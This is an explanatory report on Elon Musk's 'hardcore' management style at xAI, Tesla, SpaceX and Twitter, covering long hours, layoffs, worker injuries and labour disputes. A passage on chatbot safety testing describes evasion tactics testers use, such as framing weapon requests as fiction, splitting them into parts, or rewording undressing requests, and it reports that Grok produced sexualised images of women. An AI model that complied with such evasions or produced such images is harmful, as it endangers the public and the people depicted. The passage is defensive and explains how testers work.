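# Elon Musk's "hardcore" management style at xAI and its precedents at Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter

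## What is the hardcore style, and what is xAI?

Elon Musk is the chief executive of Tesla, which makes electric cars, and of SpaceX, which builds rockets and satellites. In October 2022 he bought the social network Twitter, now called X, and in 2023 he founded xAI, an artificial intelligence company whose main product is a chatbot named Grok. He runs these companies in much the same way, and his style is usually called "hardcore", a word he used himself. In November 2022 he emailed Twitter's staff that they would have to be "extremely hardcore" or leave with severance pay. *Banning remote work, beds at headquarters, and a ‘hardcore’ work culture* (Botros, 2022) quoted his explanation that this meant "long hours at high intensity", with only exceptional performance earning a pass. Hardcore work in Musk's sense therefore includes the threat that those who will not or cannot keep up will lose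 their jobs.

### Four practices

Musk's "hardcore" style includes four practices that are concrete enough to check: long hours, compulsory office attendance, deadlines far shorter than staff think possible, and abrupt dismissal. Adjectives such as "demanding" are harder to test and fit many bosses. SpaceX's 2026 prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, describes an "intense, mission-driven, engineering-first culture", but the same phrase could describe many start-ups in California.

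Chris Bakke, who reported directly to Musk at X for over two years, gave one of the more precise accounts of Musk's hours. According to IBTimes UK's *Former X Staff Reveals Elon Musk Works 17 Hours a Day*, Bakke wrote in November 2025 that product meetings at X began at 5 or 6 pm because Musk had already spent ten hours at Tesla. Bakke's own check-in was scheduled for 10 pm and regularly slipped to midnight or 1 am. At around 2 am Musk would nap in the office for a couple of hours, then start again with a different set of companies, seven days a week. This was Musk's schedule rather than his staff's, but employees with late check-ins had to be awake for them.

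In his first email to all of Twitter, Musk said that he would have to personally approve anyone who worked from home. A December email, which Botros also quoted, required everyone who could reasonably reach the San Francisco headquarters to be there unless they had an explicit exception, and directed all programmers and designers to the tenth floor. Musk also put beds in the building.

Deadlines are the hardest of the four to verify, because doing so means comparing the date Musk set with the date his engineers would have given. According to SpaceX's prospectus, xAI brought the first part of Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, online in 122 days, inside the shell of an existing building. That is evidence of speed, but only an earlier schedule or the word of people who were there could establish whether anyone on the project had thought it impossible. Missed deadlines count as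 well, because they still affect how people work while trying to meet them.

Dismissals under Musk stand out more for their manner than their number, since many technology companies lay off thousands. When he cut half of Twitter's workforce, some employees lost access to their work accounts before they received official notice. Musk has also threatened xAI staff with abrupt dismissal. In August 2026, he warned his AI engineers against wasting GPUs, the costly chips that train and run AI models, according to TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can’t compete*, which drew on messages reviewed by The New York Times. He said anyone who did so while the company was failing to compete "will be asked to leave immediately".

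The practices reinforce one another. Long hours are easier to enforce when everyone works in the office, and employees are less likely to ignore a deadline that seems absurd when the person who set it has just fired half the company.

### Musk's reasons

Musk's oldest argument for long hours appears in a 2014 speech to business graduates at the University of Southern California, where he said that someone who works 100 hours a week will get twice as much done in a year as someone who works 50. This is true if output per hour stays constant, which is doubtful because 100 hours a week is more than fourteen hours a day without a day off, and health experts cited by IBTimes UK warn that too little sleep reduces mental function. If the second 50 hours are half as productive as the first, the gain is 50 per cent rather than 100. Musk's argument would still hold, because he was talking about beating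 competitors, and any extra output is an advantage over a rival who stops at 50 hours. It fails only when the extra hours reduce total output because tired people make mistakes that somebody must later find and fix. How often that happens depends on the work and on how soon mistakes become apparent.

Musk also appeals to the mission. On the day SpaceX's shares began trading, he recalled having given the company less than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. KIOS's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026) reported that he had told people it was worth trying anyway, because without a new company in the field humanity would never become "a truly space-faring civilization". xAI's declared aim is to understand the universe. Someone who accepts aims on that scale will find it hard to justify taking a weekend off. But large stakes are as good a reason to work carefully as to work fast.

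The line about exceptional performance reflects a belief in small teams of very able people. If a few outstanding engineers do more than a large ordinary department, partly because they spend less time coordinating, then dismissing merely adequate staff is part of the method rather than a sign that it has failed. xAI has stayed small for its valuation. It had a little over 1,200 employees in 2025, and investors valued it at about $230 billion in January 2026. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) credits the style with extraordinary results in hardware but finds it less effective in research, where the most valuable staff can easily go elsewhere.

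### From xAI to SpaceXSI

Musk started xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers, several of whom came from Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. He wanted an AI that would be "truth seeking" and have a "rebellious streak", according to Fortune (2026). The company began as a public-benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public good alongside profit, but had dropped that status by May 2024.

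The first Grok appeared in November 2023 as a feature of X. In March 2025 xAI and X merged in an all-share deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debts. Grok and the network it posts on have had the same owner since. SpaceX's prospectus described X as a "foundational distribution and data engine", meaning that it supplies Grok with new text and people to talk to. By March 2026, about 117 million of the two services' 550 million monthly users were using Grok's features.

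SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 for $250 billion, again paying in shares. In May Musk announced that xAI would stop being a separate company and become SpaceX's AI division. SpaceX then listed on the Nasdaq on 12 June and raised about $75 billion, the largest initial public offering in history. According to KIOS, Musk is chairman and chief executive and holds roughly 85 per cent of the votes. Shareholders who dislike how he treats his engineers can sell their shares or sue, but they cannot outvote him. The listing also made the accounts public, and they show that the AI business had an operating loss of about $6.4 billion in 2025.

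The division became SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence*. In October it became SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, attributed that change to President Donald Trump's call to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It is the same organisation under all these names, and xAI remains the most convenient one.

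### How a company builds and releases a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a vast body of text, and the software adjusts the numbers after each attempt to improve later predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of GPUs. In May 2026 xAI was training Grok 5 this way at Colossus II, its second Memphis site. After this stage, a model can draw on a great deal of information but has no consistent standards of behavior, so it will continue a recipe for poison as readily as one for soup.

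Post-training teaches the model how to address people, what tone to take and what to refuse. Workers whom xAI calls AI tutors write good answers, label material or rate the model's answers, and engineers use the results to adjust the model further.

Before each conversation, the finished model also receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions in ordinary language, such as to be brief or to distrust certain sources. Engineers can rewrite this prompt in minutes without retraining the model, which makes it the quickest way to fix a chatbot. A bad edit can break the chatbot just as quickly, because changing one sentence can alter millions of answers the same day.

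Release means making the model available to the public, which xAI does with Grok through its own app and website and inside X. A cautious company lets staff try a new version first, then a small share of users, and sets release gates, which are tests the model must pass or approvals it must get before more people can use it. Grok replies publicly when people on X address it, so its bad answers can reach a large audience at once.

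Deadlines affect these stages unevenly. A training run is hard to speed up once it has started, so if it finishes late and the launch date is fixed, less time is left for post-training and testing.

### What safety work means here

Safety work at an AI company mostly involves finding harmful things a model will do and building safeguards against them. Developers can build safeguards into the training data, post-training, or the system prompt, or add a separate filter that inspects requests and answers.

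One question is whether a model helps people make weapons. Trained testers write questions about tasks such as growing a dangerous microbe, concentrating on the steps where amateurs usually fail. They ask directly, then disguise the request as part of a novel or split it into parts that look harmless on their own. Specialists grade how much the answers would really help. The testers also ask innocent questions, because refusing to tell a nursing student how a toxin works is also a failure. If the model helps too much, engineers add post-training or a filter, and the testers try again. The process is slow because few people are competent to grade the answers, and even a thousand refusals do not prove that the model will refuse the next harmful request.

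The other is whether an image tool will undress real people. Testers use photographs of adults who have consented to the test, ask the tool to remove their clothes, and count how often it complies. They also try obvious evasions, such as asking for a transparent swimsuit or making the same request in another language. The test takes no rare expertise, but testing with images of children needs special handling because in many countries producing such an image is a crime even for a tester. Testers must repeat the test on every app and website where the public can use the tool, because the rules can differ. In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of women, X restricted image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, but the function stayed free in Grok's separate app and on its website.

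Both tests take time between a finished model and its launch. They can prevent the problems they reveal only if someone has the authority to hold the launch back when the results are bad.

### Where the evidence comes from

Outsiders cannot walk around xAI's offices, and what they know of the place reaches them through people with something to gain or lose.

Musk's own posts and emails are the best evidence of what he demanded, but much weaker evidence of what happened next, because he is also the company's chief promoter. His admissions deserve more trust than his boasts. For example, The Next Web reported that he said in March 2026 that xAI was "not built right the first time around", even though SpaceX had bought the company for $250 billion the month before.

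Employees who post under their own names can be held accountable for what they say, but Musk, their colleagues and future employers can read it too. Their posts are therefore more likely to express pride and loyalty than complaints. Bakke's schedule may well be accurate to the hour, but a colleague who hated those midnight meetings had less reason to describe them in public.

Leaked messages are usually quoted accurately but selectively, because whoever leaks them picks the harsh line and leaves out the rest of the thread. The August 2026 warning about GPUs was one such leak. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* notes that the outlet could not verify the messages independently. Musk did not dispute them, and replied in public that The New York Times was "posting the obvious" as news. His reply comes close to confirming the messages, though not every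 detail.

Anonymous interviews are harder to weigh, because people who have just lost their jobs have good reason to be angry but often know the most. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* cites unnamed people familiar with the situation in reporting that xAI laid off around 60 people from its image and video team within a week in November 2026. IBTimes UK reported that the division's president disbanded a team of 60 and that some of its members lost their jobs, which suggests fewer dismissals. An account deserves more weight when several people who do not know each other give it.

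A lawsuit opens with one side's case, which lawyers write to win. Tesla shareholders, for example, are suing Musk over the $2 billion that Tesla put into xAI, and their claims are only allegations until a court rules on them. Sworn testimony is stronger evidence because lying under oath is a crime.

The same goes for company filings, because the law punishes false statements to investors. Their figures are generally more accurate than the press's. The New York Times estimated Google's payments to SpaceX for computing power at $800 million a month, while a June regulatory filing specified $920 million a month starting in October. Filings can still leave things out. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the US securities regulator four days after the listing that SpaceX's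 paperwork did not mention the exodus of xAI's co-founders.

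## How did the style work at Tesla and SpaceX?

### The Model 3 crisis

Much of Musk's style took shape in 2017 and 2018, while Tesla was struggling to mass-produce the Model 3, an electric car with a planned starting price of $35,000. A supplier told Bloomberg Businessweek, for its July 2018 article *Hell for Elon Musk Is a Midsize Sedan*, that Tesla had expected to need 28 months to reach large-scale production. After about 400,000 people reserved the car, the company cut 15 months from the schedule.

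In August 2017, Tesla told shareholders it was confident of building just over 1,500 Model 3s in the third quarter and reaching 5,000 a week by the end of the year (Tesla, 2017). It delivered 222 that quarter. The worst bottleneck was an automated line in Nevada that packed battery cells into modules. In November, Tesla postponed the 5,000-a-week target to late March 2018. In January, after building only 2,425 Model 3s in three months, it postponed the target again, to the end of June, Fortune (2018) reported. At the start of April it was building 2,020 a week, according to a company statement in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Built 34,494 Cars In The 1st Quarter* (2018). Tesla (2018) announced that it built 5,031 in the last seven days of June, about a fifth of them on a new assembly line in a tent outside the factory.

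Nine months after the sprint, Tesla's average weekly output of Model 3s was still slightly below its output in the record week. Tesla (2019) reported building 62,950 in the first quarter of 2019, or about 4,900 a week.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether Musk's engineers thought a deadline was impossible, but in this case one engineer's objection is on record. Walter Isaacson, who followed Musk for two years for his 2023 biography, described Musk's conversation with the designer of the battery line in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Step one should be to question the requirements* (2024). The designer said that the plant could make at most 1,800 battery packs a week and that building more lines would take another year. Musk replied that if this was right, Tesla was dead. He replaced the designer with a more willing manager, and by the following summer Tesla had made 5,000 cars in a week,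 sooner than the designer had thought possible but half a year after Musk's original deadline.

In April 2018 Musk tweeted that he was "back to sleeping at factory", according to Samuelson (2018), in *Tesla Has Tons of Problems*. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that he slept on the floor instead of at a hotel across the road because he wanted his circumstances to be worse than anyone else's. Workers at Tesla's main plant in Fremont, California, said that 12-hour shifts were common and that some lasted as long as 16 hours. Four said that the pressure to avoid delays had forced them to walk through raw sewage. Tesla replied that it knew of no manager who had told them to, and that two of the named workers who criticised conditions had publicly supported a union. Other employees took pride in the effort. Peter Blades, who helped design air vents for Tesla, had negotiated with his wife to work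 seven days a week for half a year, and thought that anyone unwilling to try something crazy shouldn't work there.

Dismissals could be as abrupt as any later at Twitter. Gage Coffin, a young manufacturing engineer, had worked seven days a week for eleven months when Musk summoned him at 10 p.m. one Saturday about a misaligned robot arm. Coffin could not tell whether Musk was asking about the coding, the design or the tooling. Musk called him an idiot and told him not to come back. Coffin told Isaacson that his manager lost his job a week later, and the manager's boss lost his the week after. Jon McNeill, a former Tesla executive, called the episode fairly typical of how Musk treated junior people when he was upset. JB Straubel, a co-founder, remembered having to fire personal friends and described the period as "absolutely horrific". Both men spoke on the record about a former boss, and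 neither had Coffin's reason to be bitter.

In a November 2018 interview, covered in Axios' *Elon Musk says Tesla came "within single-digit weeks" of death* (2018), Musk said that he had at times worked 120 hours a week, or more than 17 hours a day, and that "People should not work this hard." But the day after the interview aired, he tweeted that nobody had ever changed the world on 40 hours a week. When asked how many hours were right, he suggested about 80, with peaks above 100, TechCentral reported.

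Musk justified the 120-hour weeks by saying that Tesla would probably have died without them and that it had been within "single-digit weeks" of death. He was probably exaggerating. Tesla had $2.2 billion in cash at the end of June 2018, according to its *TSLA Update Letter 2018 2Q* (2018), and over the past year it had spent about $1 billion a quarter more than it took in. At that rate the cash would have lasted about six months, before counting any debts that fell due. Felix Salmon of Axios thought that Tesla had at worst been weeks away from having to sell new shares to raise money.

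### The five-step method

Musk came out of the crisis with a method for engineering work that he calls "the algorithm". He repeated it so often that his executives mouthed the words along with him, according to *During ‘the most concentrated pain’ in his life, Elon Musk saved Tesla* (Confino, 2023). In July 2021 he explained it to Tim Dodd, a space journalist, on a tour of Starbase, SpaceX's launch site in Texas.

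Musk's example was a set of fibreglass mats that a robot glued on top of the Model 3's battery pack. The robot was so slow that it held up production of the whole car. Hot Air's *Elon Musk* (2021) quotes his confession that he had gone through the steps backwards. In the right order, they are:

1. Question the requirement. Every requirement must come with the name of a person, because a person can explain it and a department cannot. When Musk asked the battery safety team whether the mats were there to protect against fire, they told him no, the mats were for noise and vibration. The noise and vibration team told him that they were for fire safety.
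2. Delete the part. Staff put microphones in two cars, one with the mats and one without, and nobody could tell the difference, so Tesla dropped the mats and bypassed the $2 million robot cell that fitted them. Musk's rule of thumb, in Everyday Astronaut's *Starbase Tour and Interview with Elon Musk* (2021), is that engineers who do not end up restoring at least 10 per cent of what they remove are not removing enough.
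3. Simplify what is left. Musk had already cut the glue down to small dabs, which was good work on a part that should not have existed.
4. Speed it up. He had also shortened the robot's path and made it move faster, again for nothing.
5. Automate last. Tesla had automated first, at Musk's insistence. He includes in this step the removal of tests during production, once the problems are understood and nearly everything that reaches the end of the line passes.

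The order of the steps makes sense because each one can make the later ones unnecessary. It also changes how the heroics of 2018 look, because part of the emergency work was undoing automation that Musk himself had pushed for. Tesla had to make a hole in the side of a building to get the machinery out.

Deleting something is safest when a mistake would show up at once. Tesla also stopped fitting little plastic caps over the pins on its battery packs, after nobody could name the person who had asked for them, and it never had trouble with bent pins. The workers who plugged in the packs at Fremont would have noticed bent pins straight away. If a factory leaves out a part that prevents a rare fire, years can pass before anyone notices the mistake. The microphones measured only noise, and Musk relied on the battery safety team's word about fire.

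Under step one, in Isaacson's wording as quoted by Senra, engineers should not accept a requirement from "the safety department" unless they know who wrote it. This guards well against pointless rules, but it also endangers sound rules whose authors have left the company. Musk's companies dismiss people readily, so many authors will have left.

### Office attendance and the Supercharger team

Musk's demands continued after the crisis. On 31 May 2022 he emailed Tesla's executive staff that remote work was "no longer acceptable". Anyone who wanted to work remotely also had to spend at least 40 hours a week in the office, or "depart Tesla", and he would judge any exceptions himself (Hetzner, 2022, *‘Pretend to work somewhere else’*). He added that Tesla asked more than this of its factory workers (Meyer and Murray, 2022). He also wrote that Tesla would treat staff who stayed away as having resigned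 (Gordon, 2022, *An Elon Musk takeover could end Twitter’s permanent work-from-home policy*).

The email allowed people to work from home only after they had spent 40 hours that week in the office. That is an ordinary full-time week, so the email did not ask for long hours. Germany's biggest union, which was organising at Tesla's plant near Berlin, responded that an employer could not dictate the rules as he liked (Lodewick, 2022, *Germany’s biggest union hits back at Elon Musk’s return-to-the-office order*).

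At the end of April 2024 Musk dismissed Rebecca Tinucci, who ran Tesla's Supercharger network, and nearly all of her roughly 500 staff. The network was the largest in the world, with more than 50,000 plugs, and Musk had long described it as a competitive advantage, according to Axios' *Everyone is in complete shock* (2024). Manufacturing Business Technology's *Former Tesla Supercharger Staffers Reveal Details of Department Fallout, Aftermath* summarises what unnamed former employees, who had just lost their jobs, told Reuters. They said Musk had wanted further layoffs, and that after Tinucci argued these would weaken the business, he fired her and everyone else.

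After the layoffs, Musk posted that Tesla's charging network would still grow, but more slowly. Ten days later he promised to spend well over $500 million on it that year, which two of Reuters' sources called a cut from the original plan. Within about two weeks of the layoffs, Tesla had begun rehiring some of the team, including Max de Zegher, its director of charging for North America, according to unnamed people cited in Fortune (2024). The number who returned was not publicly known.

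This looks a lot like step two of the method applied to people: remove nearly everything, then put back what turns out to matter. But engineers are harder to put back than parts because they look for other jobs once dismissed. Fortune reported that EnviroSpark, a much smaller charging company, received more than 100 résumés after it advertised to the team.

### Building rockets to break them

SpaceX develops rockets by making reversible mistakes. With Starship, the giant rocket that Musk wants to send to Mars, it builds prototypes quickly and flies each one hard enough that it may well explode. The engineers study what broke and change the next vehicle, so every Starship differs from the one before. A more cautious aerospace company would analyse a design until its engineers were confident in it, then build a few expensive vehicles. Musk told Dodd that blowing up the prototypes also meant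 SpaceX did not have to find room to store them.

Musk's tolerance for failure at SpaceX depended on what a failure would destroy. He thought the Space Shuttle's biggest problem was that its design froze, because every flight carried a crew and so every change put lives at risk. Starship's advantage, he said, was that it "does not have anyone on board so we can blow things up". Dragon, the capsule that takes astronauts to orbit under NASA's oversight, must never fail, and SpaceX tests it to extremes. The Falcon 9 rocket lies in between, because SpaceX could accept losing one on landing but not on the way up.

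One Friday night in July 2021, Musk drove to SpaceX's launch pad at Starbase, found nobody working, and ordered his staff to stack the rocket's two stages there within ten days. Isaacson describes what followed in *'We need to get to Mars before I die.'*, an extract from his biography of Musk. Musk demanded 500 workers from SpaceX's other sites. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's second-in-command, protested that the engineers in Florida had Falcon 9 launches to prepare, and he told her to delay the launches. Some workers slept on air mattresses because the hotels were full.

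They stacked the rocket in just over ten days. Musk had hoped that the sight of it would push the aviation regulator into approving a flight, but the regulator did not hurry, and Starship was not ready to fly for another 21 months. Isaacson, who was there, called the surge successful but a bit pointless. It had kept the team "hardcore", in his word, but had delayed other SpaceX customers.

Musk's pressure was more productive when he set a numerical target. A few weeks after the surge, he fired the head of design for Raptor, Starship's engine, and took charge of propulsion himself to cut the cost of each engine from $2 million to about $200,000. He asked a financial analyst, Lucas Hughes, which parts cost the most compared with their raw materials. Hughes could not say offhand, and Musk threatened to accept his resignation. The next day Hughes returned with the twenty worst parts, and the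 meeting ended with a plan to reach the target in twelve months. When Isaacson later asked Musk whether he had been too harsh, Musk said that he gave people "hardcore feedback, mostly accurate", and that physics did not care about hurt feelings.

### The open letter

In June 2022, some SpaceX employees circulated an open letter calling Musk a "frequent source of embarrassment", as quoted in Global Payroll Association's *SpaceX will be exempted from Labor Relations Act*. They complained about his flippant posts on sexual-harassment allegations against him, which he denied, and about managers who dismissed employees' concerns and enforced discipline unevenly. Hundreds of colleagues eventually signed the letter.

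SpaceX fired nine of those involved. One of them, engineer Tom Moline, told Reuters that Shotwell had accused him of distracting workers from getting to Mars. Reuters also saw an email in which she told him and others to focus on their jobs and on the mission. Musk uses the mission to justify long hours, and here SpaceX also used it as a reason to dismiss people for complaining.

Eight of the engineers complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects American workers who act together over their conditions. In January 2024 one of its regional directors accused SpaceX of firing them illegally and sought their reinstatement. SpaceX responded by suing, arguing that the agency's structure was unconstitutional, according to Labor Relations Update (2026). The NLRB then asked the National Mediation Board, which handles labour relations at railways and airlines,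 whether SpaceX fell under the separate law for those industries. In *53 NMB No. 8* (2026), dated 14 January, the mediation board concluded that it did. On 9 February the NLRB dropped the case for lack of jurisdiction and signalled that it would stay out of future ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* (2026).

The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the firings were lawful. SpaceX won on jurisdiction, so its employees now come under a law whose long dispute process makes striking difficult. The outcome may also matter to AI engineers, because SpaceX had bought xAI a week before the dismissal, although the agencies had been considering SpaceX as a rocket company.

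### Injuries

The rockets that SpaceX blew up carried no one, but people on the ground had to build and test them. On the 2021 tour of Starbase, Shyamal Patel, the director of Starship operations, told Dodd that he conveyed urgency to his crane operators by asking what they would do if an asteroid were going to hit the Earth in eight days. That summer a crane operator at the site missed a hand signal, a chain snapped, and Florentino Rios lost the sight in one eye. In November another crew used a crane to lift a 500-pound load with equipment designed for 300 pounds, and the load crushed a worker's hand. Nothing links either accident to Patel's remark. Reuters' *At SpaceX, worker injuries soar in Elon Musk's rush to Mars*, a November 2023 investigation, describes both accidents and documents at least 600 previously unreported injuries since 2014.

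The reporters compiled that number from lawsuits, medical records, compensation claims and emergency calls. They also used public-records requests to get injury logs that SpaceX had given safety inspectors after serious accidents. The injuries included more than 170 strains and sprains and eight accidents that led to amputations, and one worker died. The true total is higher. American employers have had to report their injuries every year since 2016, but SpaceX's sites failed to report theirs for most of those years, and about two-thirds of the injuries Reuters found came from years with no report.

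A count of 600 says little by itself about a company with 13,000 employees. The injury rates for 2022, which SpaceX reported to the government, are more useful:

| Site | Injuries and illnesses per 100 workers, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Brownsville, Texas (Starbase) | 4.8 |
| McGregor, Texas | 2.7 |
| Hawthorne, California | 1.8 |
| Redmond, Washington | 0.8 |
| Space-industry average | 0.8 |

A rate of 4.8 injuries per 100 workers means about 77 injuries a year at a site with 1,600 workers, roughly the size of Starbase. At the industry average rate, the same site would have 13. The Redmond site matched the industry average under the same chief executive, so the kind of work and the local managers must matter too.

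SpaceX did not answer Reuters' questions. One former executive said the company's leaders knew the rates were high but blamed a young workforce in a dangerous industry. That person and another former executive said the leaders thought it unfair to compare SpaceX with rivals that flew and manufactured less. A rate per 100 workers already accounts for a company's size, so this complaint holds only if SpaceX's employees do riskier jobs than those at other space companies, which is possible at a site where people weld rockets in tents. The second executive defended Musk, saying he listened to people who stood up to him about safety. Chris Cunnington, a former engineer at McGregor, thought SpaceX struck a good balance between speed and safety.

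The accident with the clearest link to haste happened at Hawthorne in January 2022, five months after Musk took charge of the Raptor engine. During a pressure test, a cover flew off a new version of the engine and fractured the skull of Francisco Cabada, a technician, who was still in a coma nearly two years later. Two employees told Reuters that managers, responding to Musk's demands for faster progress, had told engineers to end or limit tests of individual parts. Two sources said that the remaining tests had revealed a flaw in the cover, but that the corrected part was not ready in time. Managers had also turned down a training programme because it would cause delays, according to a former employee and a document Reuters reviewed.

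SpaceX told California's safety regulator that it had tested the part amply and could not reasonably have foreseen the failure. It also argued that the component's "responsible engineer" was responsible, using Musk's rule that every requirement needs a named person as a legal defence. The federal safety agency told Reuters that responsibility lies with the employer. Three employees said SpaceX fired the engineer and a manager. The state regulator fined the company $18,475.

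Tesla's injury record is more disputed. According to Confino, Isaacson put its injury rate 30 per cent above the rest of the car industry's. Tesla said its rate had fallen to about the average in 2017, and Musk said it was 6 per cent below average in the first part of 2018, during the Model 3 push. The Center for Investigative Reporting accused the company of recording work injuries as personal medical problems. Tesla called the report an ideologically motivated attack, and then added 13 injuries to its 2017 logs.

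### Output and harm

The two companies' output is much better documented than the harm to their workers. Tesla announced exactly how many cars it made because investors were waiting for the number. Nobody can say how many people were injured at SpaceX over the same period, because its sites did not report injury figures for most of those years.

It is harder to say how much Musk's pressure contributed to the output. In the months when he was sleeping at the factory, Tesla also put up a third assembly line, replaced some robots with people and stopped fitting parts it did not need. A calmer manager could have done all of that, though perhaps not by June. The best evidence that the pressure itself made a difference is the estimate of 1,800 battery packs a week from the line's designer, who knew it best and would have settled for about a third of what Tesla needed.

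Most of the evidence about what caused the harm comes from interviews, many of them anonymous. More than a dozen current and former SpaceX employees told Reuters that tired and poorly trained staff skipped safety steps to meet Musk's deadlines. The evidence is stronger in the Cabada case, because several people independently described decisions that managers made to save time in the months before the accident, and a document supports one of them.

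## What did Musk do at Twitter after the takeover?

Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022, six months after signing the deal and after a legal fight over his attempt to back out. Unlike new recruits at Tesla and SpaceX, who had some idea of what they were joining, Twitter's staff had joined a company with hybrid working and wellness allowances. Within three weeks of the takeover, Musk asked them to accept a "hardcore" way of working or leave.

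### The first day and the layoffs

On the day of the purchase, Tesla engineers came to Twitter's headquarters to review its code and tell Musk what the company needed. From noon, Twitter's own engineers could no longer change the code, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Engineers Visit Twitter Office to Review Code for Musk* (2022).

Musk immediately fired chief executive Parag Agrawal, finance chief Ned Segal, and the two heads of the legal department, Vijaya Gadde and Sean Edgett, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk to settle $128 million lawsuit with former Twitter executives* (2025). The four later sued him for more than $128 million in severance pay. They alleged that he had vowed to withhold it to recoup about $200 million of the purchase price, Feeley and Wagner (2024) reported. Musk and the company denied wrongdoing and said he fired them over their performance,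 according to Fox Business' *Musk's X settles $128 million severance pay lawsuit with former Twitter executives*. He had never managed them, but he had fought them for months over the deal. The two sides settled in autumn 2025 on undisclosed terms.

The next day, a Friday, an executive assistant asked engineers to print out 50 pages of code they had written in the past 30 days and be ready to show it to Musk, according to Platformer's *Elon takes over Twitter*, which drew on the message itself and the accounts of four employees. A few hours later, the engineers were told to stop printing and shred the pages. None of the engineers interviewed for The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Scoop* had their printouts reviewed. The request was a poor test of who was useful, because someone who had spent the month deleting unnecessary code, as Musk's own five-step method recommends, would have had little to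 print.

On 4 November Twitter announced that it would cut its workforce by half. About 3,500 people were selected for redundancy that day, according to Lauren Wegman, a senior director of human resources who testified for the company before Ireland's Labour Court, which hears employment appeals. Gary Rooney, a procurement director in Dublin and the former employee in the case, lost five of his team of nine. The company had also told his team to stop paying suppliers, and he did not know when payments would resume. Wegman said that this was an audit and that Twitter later paid every bill that was in order.

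Musk ended remote work the following week, in the email in which he reserved the right to approve exceptions himself. Rooney had been going into the office one or two days a week. In December, San Francisco city officials began investigating the beds at headquarters after a complaint, and Musk accused them of attacking companies that provided beds for tired employees, Botros reported. In April 2023, Musk said he often spent the night on a couch there himself, Pringle (2023) reported in *Elon Musk often sleeps on a couch at Twitter HQ*.

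### How the ultimatum worked

Musk sent the ultimatum on 16 November under the subject line "A Fork in the Road". He demanded "hardcore" work and wrote that Twitter would become much more engineering-driven, with the greatest sway going to people who wrote great code. WNYC's *Elon Musk gives Twitter employees an ultimatum* (2022) took this to mean that he valued engineers above designers, project managers and everyone else. Staff who wanted to stay had to click "yes" on a form by 5 p.m. New York time the next day. Anyone who did not would get three months' severance.

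Employees who ignored Musk's email lost their jobs, which would not normally happen. Those who were undecided, suspicious of the link or waiting for a lawyer's advice were treated the same as those who wanted to leave. Musk did not have to choose whom to dismiss or give anyone a reason. Everyone who stayed had made a small declaration of loyalty, which is harder to go back on than turning up for work.

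Twitter introduced the idea of resignation, which Musk's email had not mentioned, in a list of questions and answers that reached Dublin at 2:19 a.m. on 17 November, less than 20 hours before the deadline there. The company began by assuring staff that the email was genuine. It said that anyone who did not click "yes" would be confirming their decision to resign, and that nobody could have more time. Those who stayed would work from an office for whatever hours the job required, including evenings and weekends. Their benefits would change, but Twitter could not yet give details, and it had no information about future share-based pay. Those who left would have to sign a separation agreement, which was also unavailable, to receive part of the package.

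On the afternoon of the deadline, executives from Musk's other companies held a webinar about working for him. By Rooney's account, they said Musk expected long hours and enthusiasm. Rooney had hoped the webinar would make things clearer. He did not click the link, and he lost access to Twitter's systems during the night.

Wegman, who did click, saw the email as a choice rather than an ultimatum. She considered it more generous than it looked, since people who resign normally get no severance pay. Staff had been writing in public and on internal channels that they wished Twitter had laid them off. She said those who stayed worked some long hours in the early days, but this "didn't last indefinitely". She still works for X and was testifying for it, but she was under oath, and hers is one of the few accounts of working there afterwards from someone who stayed.

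Wegman said about 1,500 people worldwide did not click "yes". That is more than a third of the perhaps 4,000 employees left after the layoffs. In Dublin, 35 out of about 270 did not, or 13 per cent. The company's barrister described the Dublin result as in line with the result elsewhere, but it was well below the worldwide share, and none of the witnesses explained the difference.

| Date | Twitter staff | Source |
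|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 8,750 | Wegman, under oath |
| October 2022, at the takeover | about 7,800 | Musk |
| 4 November 2022 | about 3,500 selected for redundancy | Wegman, under oath |
| 17 November 2022 | about 1,500 did not click "yes" | Wegman, under oath |
| April 2023 | 1,500 | Musk |
| July 2025 | about 1,300 | Wegman, under oath |

If both sets of figures are right, the layoffs and the ultimatum together removed about 5,000 people and left around 2,800. By April, later cuts and resignations had removed nearly half of those who remained.

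An ultimatum like this removes people who have somewhere else to go or cannot accept the terms, whether or not the company needs them. Rooney, for example, had received a share award worth $240,000 earlier in the year for outstanding work, and managers decided on 4 November to keep him. Twitter lost him thirteen days later because he did not fill in the form. Wegman told the court that Rooney knew a great deal about the company's history and that Twitter would not have wanted to lose him.

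### Can an employee resign by saying nothing?

Rooney wrote to Twitter on 26 November that he had not resigned. The company replied on 7 December that it had treated his failure to click as notice of resignation. He refused to sign the settlement it offered, which would have waived his rights, and complained to Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission, which awarded him €550,131 in August 2024, a record for the agency. Both sides appealed.

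X's barrister argued that Rooney had understood the choice and made it. She had some good evidence. On the day of the deadline, he had told colleagues, "I can't stay under this new regime, it would break me," and had said his goodbyes. She argued that if the terms were unclear, he could have clicked "yes", waited to see what changed, and brought a complaint if he did not like it. She also told the court that nobody else had claimed unfair dismissal.

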